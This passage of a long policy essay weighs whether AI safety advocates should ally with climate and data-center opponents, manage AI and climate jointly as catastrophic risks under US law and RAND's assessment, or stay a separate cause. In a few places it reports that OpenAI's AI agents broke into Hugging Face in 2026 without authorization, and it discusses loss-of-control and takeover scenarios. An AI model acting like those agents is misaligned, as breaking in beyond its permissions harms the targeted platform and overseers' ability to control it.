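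Transformer answers Leicht with a poll in which extinction already ranked last among the public's concerns about AI, so the issue may need to be joined with others to get onto the agenda at all. This is a fair point about getting attention but a weak reply to Leicht, because a coalition can most easily trade away the demand that the fewest of its members care about.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that the climate movement can hold very different groups together because they all want to slow and reverse global warming. Striking Hollywood writers, neighbors of a data center and researchers who fear superintelligence share no comparable goal. PauseAI tries to supply one by admitting people with any concern about AI who support its proposed solutions, chiefly a pause. At a joint march in London in February 2026, described in Transformer's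 *Scream if you want to move slower!*, PauseAI's global head Maxime Fournes told the crowd that people with different worries had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down".

A coalition with one demand and many motives is the best form of the numbers argument. It works only if the partners accept the demand, and many data center opponents reject even a moratorium on construction. The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States*, a July 2026 report, found some organizers asking for transparency, environmental protection and well-paid union jobs while opposing moratoriums like New York's. Their crowds are therefore not potential votes for a bill that combines a construction moratorium with AI safety rules. They might still help occasionally. Understanding AI notes that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, for example, endorsed SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety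 bill. The union did so without merging its campaigns with another group's.

### An alliance proposed in 2024

In 2024, before the present coalition formed, an advocate of slowing AI development proposed to other effective altruists that they seek the climate movement's help, with little success. The proposal relied on projections by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI could need about 5 percent of US electricity production by 2026, 20 percent by 2028 and the equivalent of all of it by 2030. Clean power probably couldn't grow that fast, so companies would have to burn a great deal of fossil fuel, which would give climate advocates their own reason to oppose the largest training runs. Climate advocates also had a wide audience and experience getting governments to regulate heavy emitters, and they could hold tech companies to their climate pledges.

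The plan's main attraction was that people could support it without believing in superintelligence. A politician who thought the idea absurd could still vote to limit training runs because of their emissions. A drawback acknowledged in the proposal was that climate groups might ask for faster growth in clean energy instead, which would do nothing to slow AI.

One critic replied that the plan would make AI risk more partisan and would fail just when it mattered. Governments regularly put national security and economic competition ahead of the climate. If AI became valuable enough to use a large share of a country's electricity, the critic argued, governments would sideline both climate advocates and local objectors. They could defend this on climate grounds, because very capable AI might make it much cheaper to cut emissions later. The proposal's author answered that governments are under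 the same pressure to override safety arguments, so the two kinds of argument should be judged by which one governments override less often.

Events since then have partly supported the critic. Klein and Taylor both describe tech companies that once presented themselves as climate leaders but dropped their climate commitments in order to compete in AI. National climate politics also weakened. Yoder (2026), in *Climate Activists Take on a New Foe*, reports that the Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate, labor and social justice groups, ceased to exist on December 31, 2025.

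Local objectors have done much better than the critic expected. They blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026, according to Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026). Some of these projects will presumably be built elsewhere. Understanding AI describes a developer that withdrew a proposal in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar one a hundred miles north. The critic's prediction was also about a future when AI's value is obvious to governments, so a few years of local success can't refute it.

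The 2024 proposal assumed that AI safety advocates would have to recruit climate groups to the fight against data centers, but most joined on their own. Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026) explains that climate campaigners had spent decades looking for an issue that was local, immediate and winnable. In 2026 the Climate Emergency Fund, which finances activists, redirected over a third of its grants to campaigns on these issues. These groups can already stop data centers from being built without help from people who fear superintelligence. The proposal identified a real shared interest in limiting fossil-fueled computing, but that interest is a better basis for cooperation on particular projects and limits than for a lasting alliance.

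### A halt as leverage

Supporters of a data center moratorium often say they want it as a means to other goals. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), an essay in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, calls it "the only leverage we have" for bringing AI under democratic control. Taylor told Democracy Now! that data centers are local chokepoints where people without money or political connections can disrupt the industry's plans. She hopes this pressure will let Democrats demand much more, including a jobs guarantee and a requirement that AI run on green energy.

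The argument depends on what happens when Congress does nothing. Companies are now free to build unless Congress passes a law against it, so they can get their way by blocking one. Under the moratorium in the U.S. Senate bill, they could not build until Congress passed a new law, so they would have to bargain for it. Each partner would have a reason to stay in the coalition until that law included its own demand. Safety advocates could hold out for government review of new models, unions for protection against job losses, and neighbors for a local veto.

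This is the only one of the four arguments that clearly favors a joint bill, because the partners gain their bargaining power by tying every demand to the same halt. But they would first need enough votes to pass the moratorium, and a majority that strong could probably pass some AI rules directly. The partners might also split as soon as the moratorium passed. Neighbors of proposed sites would already have what they wanted and have reason to resist any law that let building resume, while safety advocates would want to trade the halt for strong rules on models. The companies could exploit this by offering one partner a generous deal. Congress could also end the halt at any time by passing another law, even a weak one.

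Waging Nonviolence describes two European halts on new data centers that had very different results. In Ireland, campaigners built a coalition around a moratorium bill, but the halt came in 2021 from the grid operator, which stopped connecting data centers around Dublin for fear of blackouts. When it lapsed in December 2025, the campaigners had no political victory to defend. In the Netherlands, residents and Extinction Rebellion activists fought a Meta data center planned for Zeewolde. The government imposed a moratorium on new sites of the largest kind, Meta gave up in July 2022, and the country later restricted such sites to two locations. The Dutch case is good evidence that a pause can lead to lasting rules. But those rules covered where companies could build, which was the campaign's concern, and Waging Nonviolence mentions no attempt to win rules on AI models in exchange for ending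 the pause.

Similarly, an American town can require quieter equipment or lower water use before it approves a data center, but it has no authority to require safety tests on frontier models. If enough towns refuse data centers, the companies may well ask Congress for a law that overrides local bans.

Some critics of the moratorium share its supporters' aims. The environmental scholar Holly Buck argued in Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) that moratoria will not produce democratic control. Democracy Now! quotes her warning that a halt would push environmental burdens onto places with weaker safeguards, and she would prefer to regulate AI as a public utility. Taylor replied that she also wants democratic governance but that nobody can get it without leverage. Purser objected in Asterisk, on more practical grounds, that a single bill covering safety, jobs and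 utility costs makes progress on each less likely. One reader answered that the bill could be useful even if it never passed, because it introduces people who worry about the environment or their jobs to the idea of AI risk while taking their own concerns seriously. That argument supports proposing the bill and campaigning together, but not enacting it.

### What climate campaigners have learned

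Felix De Simone worked in environmental policy before he became organizing director of PauseAI US. He told Transformer that climate campaigning had taught him not to trust industry or let it set the narrative, because companies like Exxon knowingly lied about the effects of fossil fuels. He thinks some AI safety advocates have yet to learn this and still treat certain AI companies as the "good guys".

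Environmental campaigners also have experience arguing for precaution, meaning action before harm is certain. Their best-known success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to restrict chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. AI safety advocates want similar precaution when they ask for licensing before a model has caused a catastrophe. But the ozone treaty was an easier case, because it covered a small group of chemicals and manufacturers could develop substitutes.

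*Notes from the other existential risk*, a newsletter essay by a longtime climate campaigner, lists five of the climate movement's mistakes that AI safety advocates might avoid. In one, many people came to see 1.5°C of warming as a single point of no return, although scientists had described many irreversible thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain why they hadn't already lost. The essay suggests that arguments over when artificial general intelligence will arrive could create a similar misunderstanding, since there may be no single moment when AI turns from safe to dangerous. Climate campaigners also treated adaptation as surrender for years. The equivalent mistake in AI would be to neglect preparing society for dangerous models because it seems like giving up on preventing them.

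Another of the essay's lessons concerns whether to build a broad movement. Campaigners relied for years on graphs and frightening forecasts, which left many people in denial or feeling helpless, and did better when they talked about everyday life. The essay also adopts the writer Roman Krznaric's idea that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready for use. AI policy still lacks the disruptive movement, though it has plenty of proposals and had something like a crisis in 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

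The climate record only partly supports the case for movements, though. The same essay attributes much of the recent progress to China, which makes over 80 percent of the world's solar panels and whose clean energy boom helped rule out some of the worst warming scenarios. A cheap substitute for fossil fuels thus helped climate policy. AI safety advocates have no similar substitute to offer a company or government that wants the most capable model available. The case for restraint is also harder to make with AI because, as the essay observes, nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. On the other hand, only a handful of companies build frontier models, while the climate has billions of polluters.

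AI safety advocates can learn most of this without a coalition or a joint bill. They can read about it, ask for advice or hire climate organizers, as Humans in Control did when it made a co-founder of 350.org its executive director. Former climate activists also disagree about whether to form an alliance. De Simone wants a broad movement with a shared demand, while Nguyen expects the allies to overwhelm the cause.

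## The case for managing AI and climate together as global catastrophic risks

Some officials and risk scholars group AI with climate change because they think governments neglect rare, worldwide disasters as a class. Such a disaster will probably not happen during any one politician's term, most of the people a precaution would save live abroad or in the future, and officials may have no earlier case to learn from. Each ministry also tends to watch only the dangers in its own field. They propose that one office assess all of these risks, or that one law require their assessment, so that a government can compare them and find the ones nobody is handling.

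Supporters of this approach don't have to agree on who is to blame for each risk. Their lists often include asteroids and supervolcanoes, for which nobody is to blame.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The US Congress wrote this approach into law in December 2022, when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defense bill. Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the original version that June. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, in *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), conceded that such catastrophes are unlikely and hard to foresee, but wanted the government better prepared for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* supported the bill because governments seemed "woefully unprepared"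 for major disasters, natural or man-made.

The Act, now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It uses "existential risk" only for possible human extinction. Its examples of threats are nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt and severe climate change, supervolcanoes, asteroid or comet impacts, and deliberate or accidental harm from emerging technologies. The Act doesn't name AI, although the Senate committee had mentioned the abuse of AI as a possible emerging risk.

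The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must coordinate an assessment of these risks, involving senior officials from across the government, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the departments of Energy and Commerce. A report was due to Congress within a year, and another is due every ten years after that. The Act also requires a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, followed by a national exercise to test it. The planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed and that the armed forces can't help much.

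None of this restricts an AI developer or a polluter. According to the U.S. Code, the Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. The Senate committee's version would have gone somewhat further by creating an interagency committee co-chaired by a representative of the president. The enacted text leaves that committee out, so the Act created no new office to act on the joint assessment. The modest scope probably helped the bill pass. It had sponsors from both parties, the Senate committee approved it by voice vote, and the Congressional Budget Office found that it placed no mandates on private companies.

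### How RAND rated the two risks

The Department of Homeland Security assigned the assessment to a research center that the RAND Corporation runs for it. RAND announced the result in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) on October 31, 2024, ten months after the first report to Congress was due. The team counted AI as an emerging technology and gave it its own chapter.

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews unclassified research on six hazards. For each hazard, it examines how a catastrophe could happen, what it would do, how good the evidence is and what could reduce the risk. It considers four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. An event could therefore count as a catastrophe even if it killed few people.

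Congress had asked for expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, including its likelihood. The RAND team chose not to make probabilities its main product because it had little confidence in them for new or poorly understood hazards, and it thought that ranking such different processes by probability would mislead more than inform. Asteroids and supervolcanoes were the only hazards for which it considered the evidence good enough to call a global catastrophe very unlikely. The team could compare how well people understand AI and climate change, but it could not determine which is more dangerous. This is awkward for supporters of joint assessment, who hope that it will show governments where to spend the next dollar.

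The assessment treats AI mainly as an amplifier of other risks. An asteroid or a nuclear weapon does physical damage directly, but an AI system has to act through people, machines or institutions. It might help someone design a pathogen, for example, or give a commander a false warning of a nuclear attack. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe and little rigorous modeling. They cited a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. The assessment used this measure of professional opinion only to illustrate the uncertainty.

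The team was dismissive about loss of control. It saw no compelling evidence that AI could take over within 30 years and described the scenarios as thought exercises. That judgment looks much weaker since the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which was far from a catastrophe but in which OpenAI's agents did something serious that nobody had authorized. The Act requires a report only every ten years, so the next one isn't due until the end of 2033. That interval may be sensible for supervolcanoes, but an assessment of AI can be out of date within two years.

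RAND was able to quantify the risk from climate change. It estimated a more than 90 percent chance that warming this century will exceed 2°C under existing policies and commitments, and a less than 1 percent chance that it will exceed 4°C. It considered 2°C catastrophic for some places and regions but not for the world, and was not sure that even 4 or 5°C would cause a global catastrophe. In RAND's assessment, the evidence for AI risk is weaker, while climate change is well documented but may not reach the Act's threshold.

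| | AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Grows as systems become more capable and more widely used; some harms could be sudden and others gradual | Builds up over decades, with both sudden disasters and slow changes such as rising seas |
| Likelihood of catastrophe | Deeply uncertain | Regional catastrophe likely; extreme warming improbable but possibly catastrophic worldwide |
| Evidence | Little data and little rigorous modeling | Good observations and solid temperature projections to 2050; weak knowledge of tipping points and knock-on effects |
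| Prevention | Safer design, human oversight, monitoring after release, or a pause until safety protocols exist | Many tested ways to cut emissions; experimental geoengineering |
| Recovery | No plan considered practical, because the pathways are too uncertain | Existing disaster response and recovery, on a larger scale |

The last row shows a problem with the Act, whose main practical requirement is a strategy for keeping people supplied after a catastrophe. That suits a hurricane or an asteroid much better than an AI system that has escaped control. Willis and colleagues thought recovery planning was inapplicable to AI because nobody knew what people would be recovering from. Stores of food and backup power would still help if an AI-assisted attack shut down the electric grid. But most AI safety advocates want to prevent dangerous models from being built or released, which the Act does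 nothing to achieve.

RAND advised combining measures that help against many hazards with measures designed for just one. Stronger public institutions, more resilient communities and better civil defense would help in many kinds of catastrophe, including ones that no one has thought of, while a spacecraft that can deflect an asteroid would help only against asteroids. The team thought that FEMA and other agencies could use existing plans to start organizing a response to well-understood regional hazards, such as stronger hurricanes, but that advanced AI would require new methods and institutions.

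### Warnings from world leaders and scientists

Outside the United States, the best-known official to pair the two dangers is António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he called for far more attention to the climate crisis and the "ungoverned expansion" of artificial intelligence. He had made a similar pairing there a year earlier. He argued that greenhouse gases and AI models both cross borders, but governments were failing to act together on either.

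In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on how to govern it. The Davos speech of 2025 can't have been the cause, because governments had already agreed in September 2024 to set up both. The measures also covered only AI. Climate change has its own treaties, annual summits and scientific panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which dates from 1988. The comparison with climate change may have given diplomats a model for the AI panel, but they set it up as a separate institution.

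The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947 to symbolize how close humanity was to nuclear destruction, represented by midnight. The Bulletin added climate change in 2007 and, over the following decade, also began to discuss emerging technologies, including AI, in its clock statements. In January 2026 it set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. A single clock is easy to remember, but it doesn't show how much each danger contributed to the setting. The Bulletin proposed separate remedies for climate change and military AI. Governments would have to decide on these separately, and the clock has no formal role in those decisions.

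An open letter that the Future of Life Institute wrote with The Elders in February 2024 came closer to a joint program. The Elders are a group of former political leaders and other public figures that Nelson Mandela founded. The two organizations asked governments for "long-view leadership" on threats to all of humanity, and specifically to finance the move away from fossil fuels, restart nuclear arms control talks, conclude a treaty on pandemics, and begin building global governance to make AI "a force for good, not a runaway risk".

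The clearest progress since the letter has been on pandemics. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but they had been negotiating since before the letter, so little of the credit belongs to it. The UN's new panel and dialogue on AI are at least a start on what the letter requested, although neither can restrict a developer. No government seems to have responded to the letter with a measure that covers AI and climate change together. The signatories may not mind, since they requested four separate policies.

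Joint lists can also narrow what people mean by AI risk. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, near-Earth asteroids and AI in military decision-making. According to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025), the report proposes better global governance as the common remedy. But military use is only one part of catastrophic AI risk. Diplomats could agree to keep AI out of nuclear command and still leave companies free to build superintelligence.

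### Common producers and chain reactions

Luke Kemp, an existential risk researcher at the University of Cambridge, gives another reason to study these dangers together. His 2021 BBC essay *Agents of Doom* argues that a small number of powerful and often secretive organizations produce most catastrophic risk. They include the armed forces of nuclear states, fossil fuel companies and the technology companies trying to build very capable AI. Most people have no say in these activities, so Kemp wants more democratic control over the few who do. Campaigners who blame big tech and the fossil fuel industry make a similar argument, but Kemp's also covers nuclear weapons and doesn't depend on business ties between the industries.

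The description fits AI, which has only a handful of frontier developers, better than it fits climate change. The 2017 *Carbon Majors Report* traced 71 percent of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988 to 100 fossil fuel producers, but most of those emissions occurred when customers burned the fuel. A government could stop a company from training a model without immediately affecting most people's lives, while shutting down a large oil producer would quickly raise the price of heating and transport. Kemp's argument also can't justify the full list of hazards in the American law, because the list includes supervolcanoes, which companies don't cause.

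Willis and colleagues at RAND describe a different common cause. Companies pollute partly because their decisions leave out the value of clean air and healthy forests. The team compares this to misalignment in AI, where a system pursues a goal that leaves out something people care about. The two problems can combine. An AI system that a farming company uses to maximize its harvest might speed up deforestation if nobody has told it to value forests. The analogy is good, but the two problems require different work. Economists can put a price on carbon and leave companies to respond, whereas AI researchers still lack a reliable way to give a system the goals they intend.

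One catastrophe can also make another more likely. The RAND assessment gives the example of climate change shifting human and animal populations, which spreads diseases to new places and raises the risk of a pandemic. A severe pandemic could weaken governments and increase the danger of war, which would make it harder for countries to deal with anything else. AI could add to several of these risks, or it could reduce them, for instance by speeding up the development of vaccines or clean energy.

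In 2013, Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described a sequence of disasters that they called a double catastrophe. In their scenario, governments cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere while greenhouse gases continue to accumulate. The particles fall out within a few years, so governments must keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped this work, temperatures would quickly rise toward the level they would have reached without it, just when societies were least able to cope. A catastrophe involving AI could interrupt the work in the same way.

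A climate agency and an AI agency that didn't communicate could both overlook a danger of this kind. That is probably the best argument for a joint assessment, though the evidence for any particular chain of events is thin. The RAND team had low confidence in assessments of such indirect pathways. A joint office could always think of another plausible chain, so it would need a way to decide which ones deserved money.

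### Are the risks too different to manage together?

Critics can object that the two risks differ in almost every way that matters to a regulator. Climate damage builds up over decades, and emissions and warming have agreed units, so a government can set a target for 2050 and check its progress every year. AI risk has no agreed unit, and experts disagree about whether a catastrophe is possible. A company may go from a safe model to a dangerous one in a single training run, and a regulator may have only weeks to decide whether to block a release, using tests whose meaning is disputed.

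It is also debatable whether climate change belongs among the neglected risks. Almost every country has joined the Paris Agreement, thousands of scientists study the subject, and many governments have a climate ministry. Including it could draw attention away from risks that have none of these. Kemp and ten colleagues addressed part of this objection in *Climate Endgame* (2022), where they called the possibility of climate-driven societal collapse or extinction "dangerously underexplored". They argued that governments and scientists have paid attention to climate change but too little to its worst outcomes.

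Defenders of joint management can also answer that the contrast in speed between the two risks is too simple. Benjamin Boudreaux, who worked on the RAND assessment, told a panel in March 2024 that he was concerned about small harms that get worse over time. "Like climate change, AI might be a slow-moving catastrophe," he said (*Is AI an Existential Risk?*, RAND, 2024). *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and includes environmental risk among its six catastrophic risks from AI. Climate change can also be abrupt if an ice sheet or a forest passes a point beyond which it can't recover.

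This reply rebuts the claim that AI risk is always sudden, but it will not reassure people who fear a sudden takeover, since a system designed to notice gradual harm could miss one. A government that accepted Boudreaux's view might reasonably rely on yearly reviews of AI's effects on society, whereas one that expected a sudden loss of control would want inspectors inside AI companies before the next training run.

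Scientists agree on how to measure temperature, but Willis and colleagues found no consistent definition of the point at which warming becomes a global catastrophe. This also weakens the claim that climate change has an agreed metric. Estimates of the worst outcomes vary enormously, with experts putting the chance that the Amazon rainforest will collapse by 2100 under moderate warming anywhere from 5 to 95 percent. People who study the extremes of climate change therefore face some of the same problems as those who study AI, and the two groups could share methods for making decisions without reliable probabilities. RAND recommended testing each plan against many possible futures and choosing one that does reasonably well in most of them, instead of the best plan for a single forecast.

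Finally, defenders can say that a joint office doesn't need to treat its risks alike. Emergency agencies already prepare for both earthquakes and floods, although only floods come with much warning. A joint office could look for ways one disaster might trigger another, find neglected risks and fund measures that help in many disasters, while specialists regulated emissions and AI models under separate laws. This answers most of the objection, but it also means that the case for joint management is mainly about assessment and preparedness. It gives Congress little reason to put emission limits and AI licensing in the same bill.

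Congress could improve the American law by requiring a report on AI every year while leaving supervolcanoes on the ten-year schedule. It could also restore the interagency committee from the Senate version and require agencies to respond publicly to its findings, including any finding that nobody is handling a particular risk. AI and climate change would then share an assessment process.

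## The case for keeping AI safety a separate cause

Separatists, who want to keep AI safety apart from other causes, object to shared campaigns and bills. They fear that people who might accept strict rules on AI will reject them if the rules seem part of a political program they dislike. A joint government report on AI and climate change, by contrast, does not require AI safety advocates to campaign against pipelines.

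### Politics the mission requires

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, begins with an astronomer who discovers an asteroid that has a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and raises money to deflect it, but between appearances she posts constantly about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people will wonder how worried she really is about the asteroid and will start to see it as one more political cause.

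The essay accepts the political work that AI safety needs to achieve its aims, such as getting governments to regulate compute or sign treaties with rivals, and calls it "load-bearing". It calls all other politics, including opinions on immigration, the Middle East and housing, "hobby politics". It argues that all AI safety advocates share one stock of credibility with people who don't already agree with them, and that every hobby opinion uses some of it up. One advocate's posts about immigration could therefore lose another advocate a Republican vote on licensing.

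Data centers are harder to classify. Limiting compute is essential to the mission, so an AI safety group could support a construction halt for that reason and stay within the essay's rule. It would break the rule if it also campaigned over the sites' water use or demanded that they run on renewable power. Under the same rule, the moratorium bill's condition on government review of AI models is part of the mission, but its conditions on union labor and electricity prices are not.

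The essay proposes three rules. Organizations should be formally nonpartisan, take no positions on other subjects, and make no endorsements except perhaps over AI safety. Individuals should keep their other causes more private the more public their role is. The movement should cultivate champions on both the left and the right. PauseAI, which admits people with any worry about AI but mainly asks for a pause, could follow all three. Irreplaceable would break the first, because its plan includes protections for workers as well as measures against catastrophic risk.

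One reader tested the argument on two activists. Greta Thunberg once treated climate change as an existential threat but seemed to have dropped it for other causes, so the reader wondered whether she still believed it was one. Richard Stallman, the free software campaigner, posts about almost everything, yet the reader never doubted that he takes climate change seriously. The essayist replied that each unrelated opinion still drives some people away without helping the main cause.

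An experiment with 541 Indian adults gives the essayist some support. Sabherwal, Shreedhar and van der Linden (2022), in *Inoculating against threats to climate activists' image*, showed participants tweets in which Thunberg backed India's farmers' protest. Those who opposed the protest then rated her less effective on climate. But the protest had little obvious connection to global warming, while AI is clearly connected to it through data center emissions. People may be more forgiving when the second cause seems relevant.

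### How climate change became a party question

The essay's main evidence is the history of American climate politics. Campaigners asked people to save the planet for their children, a message that should have suited everyone, but the issue still divided the parties. The essay gives three reasons. First, industries that stood to lose from carbon taxes and drilling limits spent decades presenting climate change as a left-wing concern. Second, the proposed remedies, such as regulation and international agreements, already appealed to the left. The third reason, and the only one about bundling, is that activists then took up so many other causes that skeptical Republicans decided climate policy was part of a package they disliked.

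Democrats and Republicans did agree on major environmental treaties early on. AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of a longer report by Jeffrey Heninger, notes that the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer unanimously and that Ronald Reagan called it a "monumental achievement". In 1992 the Senate approved the UN climate convention, which George H. W. Bush's administration supported, without recording individual votes.

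By then the industry campaign had begun. Fossil fuel producers and manufacturers had set up the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, and it spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions before disbanding in 2001. One conservative think tank published its first skeptical work on climate science in 1991, but most other conservative think tanks had no public position until about 1996.

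Two defeats made the division worse. In 1993 Bill Clinton's administration proposed a broad energy tax, but the proposal was so unpopular that the administration had to settle for a much weaker gasoline tax. Republicans won the House the next year, partly by opposing the energy tax. In 1997 the Senate unanimously rejected in advance any climate treaty that restricted developed countries but not developing ones, and Vice President Al Gore then helped conclude such a treaty in Kyoto. In surveys before and after the Kyoto debate, overall opinion was unchanged, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans had moved in opposite directions.

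Heninger thinks environmentalists could have prevented much of this by seeking Republican allies as energetically as they worked with Gore. In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, he also warns other movements about mission creep, in which a group gradually adopts its allies' goals. He observes that more people agree with environmentalists about the environment alone than about the environment, abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict together. He blames the fossil fuel companies and think tanks more than the activists, but concentrates on the activists because other movements can learn from the activists' choices.

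Heninger's conclusion has weak support. *A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"*, a critique on LessWrong, found little evidence in his report that the movement's own choices caused the division. Heninger concedes that nobody knows how closely environmental groups were tied to social justice causes when the division began. The critique suggests instead that the division arose because politicians in the 1990s first proposed policies that would seriously reduce fossil fuel profits, and the industry was powerful enough to win over a major party. If so, environmentalists could have kept quiet about every other issue and still lost the Republicans. AI safety advocates may face the same problem, because licensing would cost AI companies money whatever its supporters think about climate change.

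The political scientist David Karol dates the division earlier. His *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (2018) uses the League of Conservation Voters' ratings, which score members of Congress from 0 to 100. Democrats scored somewhat higher from the start, around 1970, and the role of party has grown continuously since the late 1970s. Karol considers Reagan the key figure because he sided with the pro-development "Sagebrush Rebellion", though he later supported the ozone treaty. The gap between Democratic and Republican senators from the same state is about as wide as the gap in the Senate as a whole, so the parties' changing geography doesn't explain it.

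Karol's later work, *Red, Green, and Blue* (2019), suggests that much of the bundling resulted from polarization. In Karol's account, environmentalists moved toward the Democrats as they fought business lobbies with ties to the Republicans. They then had to cooperate with other groups close to the Democrats, and changed their positions to do so. They came to support immigration reform, joined unions on trade, and worked with civil rights groups on judicial nominations.

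The most conspicuous recent examples come from 350.org and the Sierra Club. Singhal (2025), in *Why is the climate movement standing up for Palestine?*, answered supporters who had asked 350.org to stick to climate. Blackford (2025), in *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage*, defended the Sierra Club's place in a "broad, powerful movement" as necessary to its environmental goals. These positions came decades after the parties divided, so they can't have driven Republicans away in the 1990s, though they may make it harder to win them back.

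The best evidence on public opinion concerns party leaders. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage from 1986 to 2014, and found that Republican voters grew more skeptical of climate science after prominent Democrats spoke in support of it. According to Big Think's account of the study, the leaders' statements came before the changes in opinion. An experiment with 3,000 Americans also supported this finding. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that following the news strongly predicted conservatives' doubts about global warming but had no influence on their views of evolution. This makes general distrust of science a less likely explanation for their doubts about global warming.

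These studies support the essay's third rule much better than its first two. A Democrat who talked only about climate change could still have provoked the Republican reaction. Similarly, Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence could polarize AI safety without mentioning the environment. A movement worried about polarization needs Republican advocates more than it needs to avoid talking about pollution.

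But early climate politics did suffer from bundling in one respect. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator from Colorado, advised supporters of energy conservation to "try to ride the global warming issue", because conservation would be the right policy even if the theory of global warming was wrong. The 1993 tax applied to energy instead of carbon dioxide, so it also covered nuclear and hydroelectric power. Both gave opponents some reason to suspect that climate change was a pretext. If an AI safety campaign asked for a halt to data centers because of their emissions, its opponents could likewise say that the emissions were a pretext.

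The essay's claim that "a polarized issue is a stalled issue" is a little too strong. In 2022, Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the most important federal climate law so far, on party-line votes. But their previous major climate bill had failed in the Senate 12 years earlier, and in between, presidents of the two parties repeatedly canceled each other's climate rules. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years can't plan on waiting 12 years for a law.

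### What weak claims cost

The most direct attack on the moratorium came from an AI safety advocate who shares Sanders's fear of superintelligence and wants an international treaty against it. In a March 2026 LessWrong post, written after Sanders had announced the bill but before he introduced it, the advocate predicted that a halt would barely slow AI and might make stronger rules harder to pass.

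The advocate credited Sanders with emphasizing the right dangers. But Sanders's bill would stop the construction of data centers, which much of the public dislikes for their water and energy use, so people would take it for an environmental measure whatever he said. A tax on compute, which the advocate mentioned as an alternative, would have been harder to misread.

The advocate also thought that many of the environmental complaints were wrong. Understanding AI likewise says that data centers use little water compared with factories, farms or leisure. An AI safety group that repeats the complaint about water may lead voters to doubt its other claims. Voters can look up how much water a data center uses, but they can't similarly check whether a future AI system will escape human control, so they have to decide whom to trust on that question. If they catch a campaigner exaggerating about the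 local aquifer, they have a reason not to trust the same campaigner about extinction.

A joint campaign could drop the bad claims about water and rely on environmentalists' good ones, such as that other customers sometimes pay for the grid upgrades a data center needs. But concern about water brings many people to the meetings, as in Howell Township, and campaigners are unlikely to correct a crowd they have worked hard to assemble.

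Environmental groups have a similar worry about their partners. Many people on the left regard warnings that AI could cause human extinction as advertising for AI companies, and they could lose respect for a group known for careful work on pollution if it repeated those warnings.

### The label that later laws would inherit

The advocate worried more about future bills. In 2024 many people in the technology industry turned against what they considered progressive overreach, and some of them, such as the investor David Sacks, now influence federal AI policy. They could cite a Sanders moratorium as proof that AI regulation is left-wing environmentalism "dressed up in safety language". A later bill to control compute would then have to overcome that reputation, even if it contained nothing about the environment.

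The advocate was not certain of this. They thought the best outcome was for the bill to make a pause respectable in Washington and then fail, but conceded that a six-to-twelve-month halt might turn out well if it left the most important decisions to a better president.

In an Asterisk essay, Nat Purser reaches a similar conclusion from the text of the bill, calling its conditions a "progressive policy grab bag". The bill was unlikely to pass, so it would matter mainly for how other politicians reacted. Purser thought it might establish AI safety as a left-wing issue just when the field needed support from both parties, but might also push Republicans to think harder about AI governance. Purser would prefer separate measures, including a better-funded AI safety institute that could require tests of frontier models, stronger chip export controls, and protection for whistleblowers.

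Purser also noted that AI safety came last in Sanders's February statement. A reader commenting at Asterisk objected that it came first in the March announcement. Purser replied that the bill's requirements still emphasized labor and resources as much as the February statement had.

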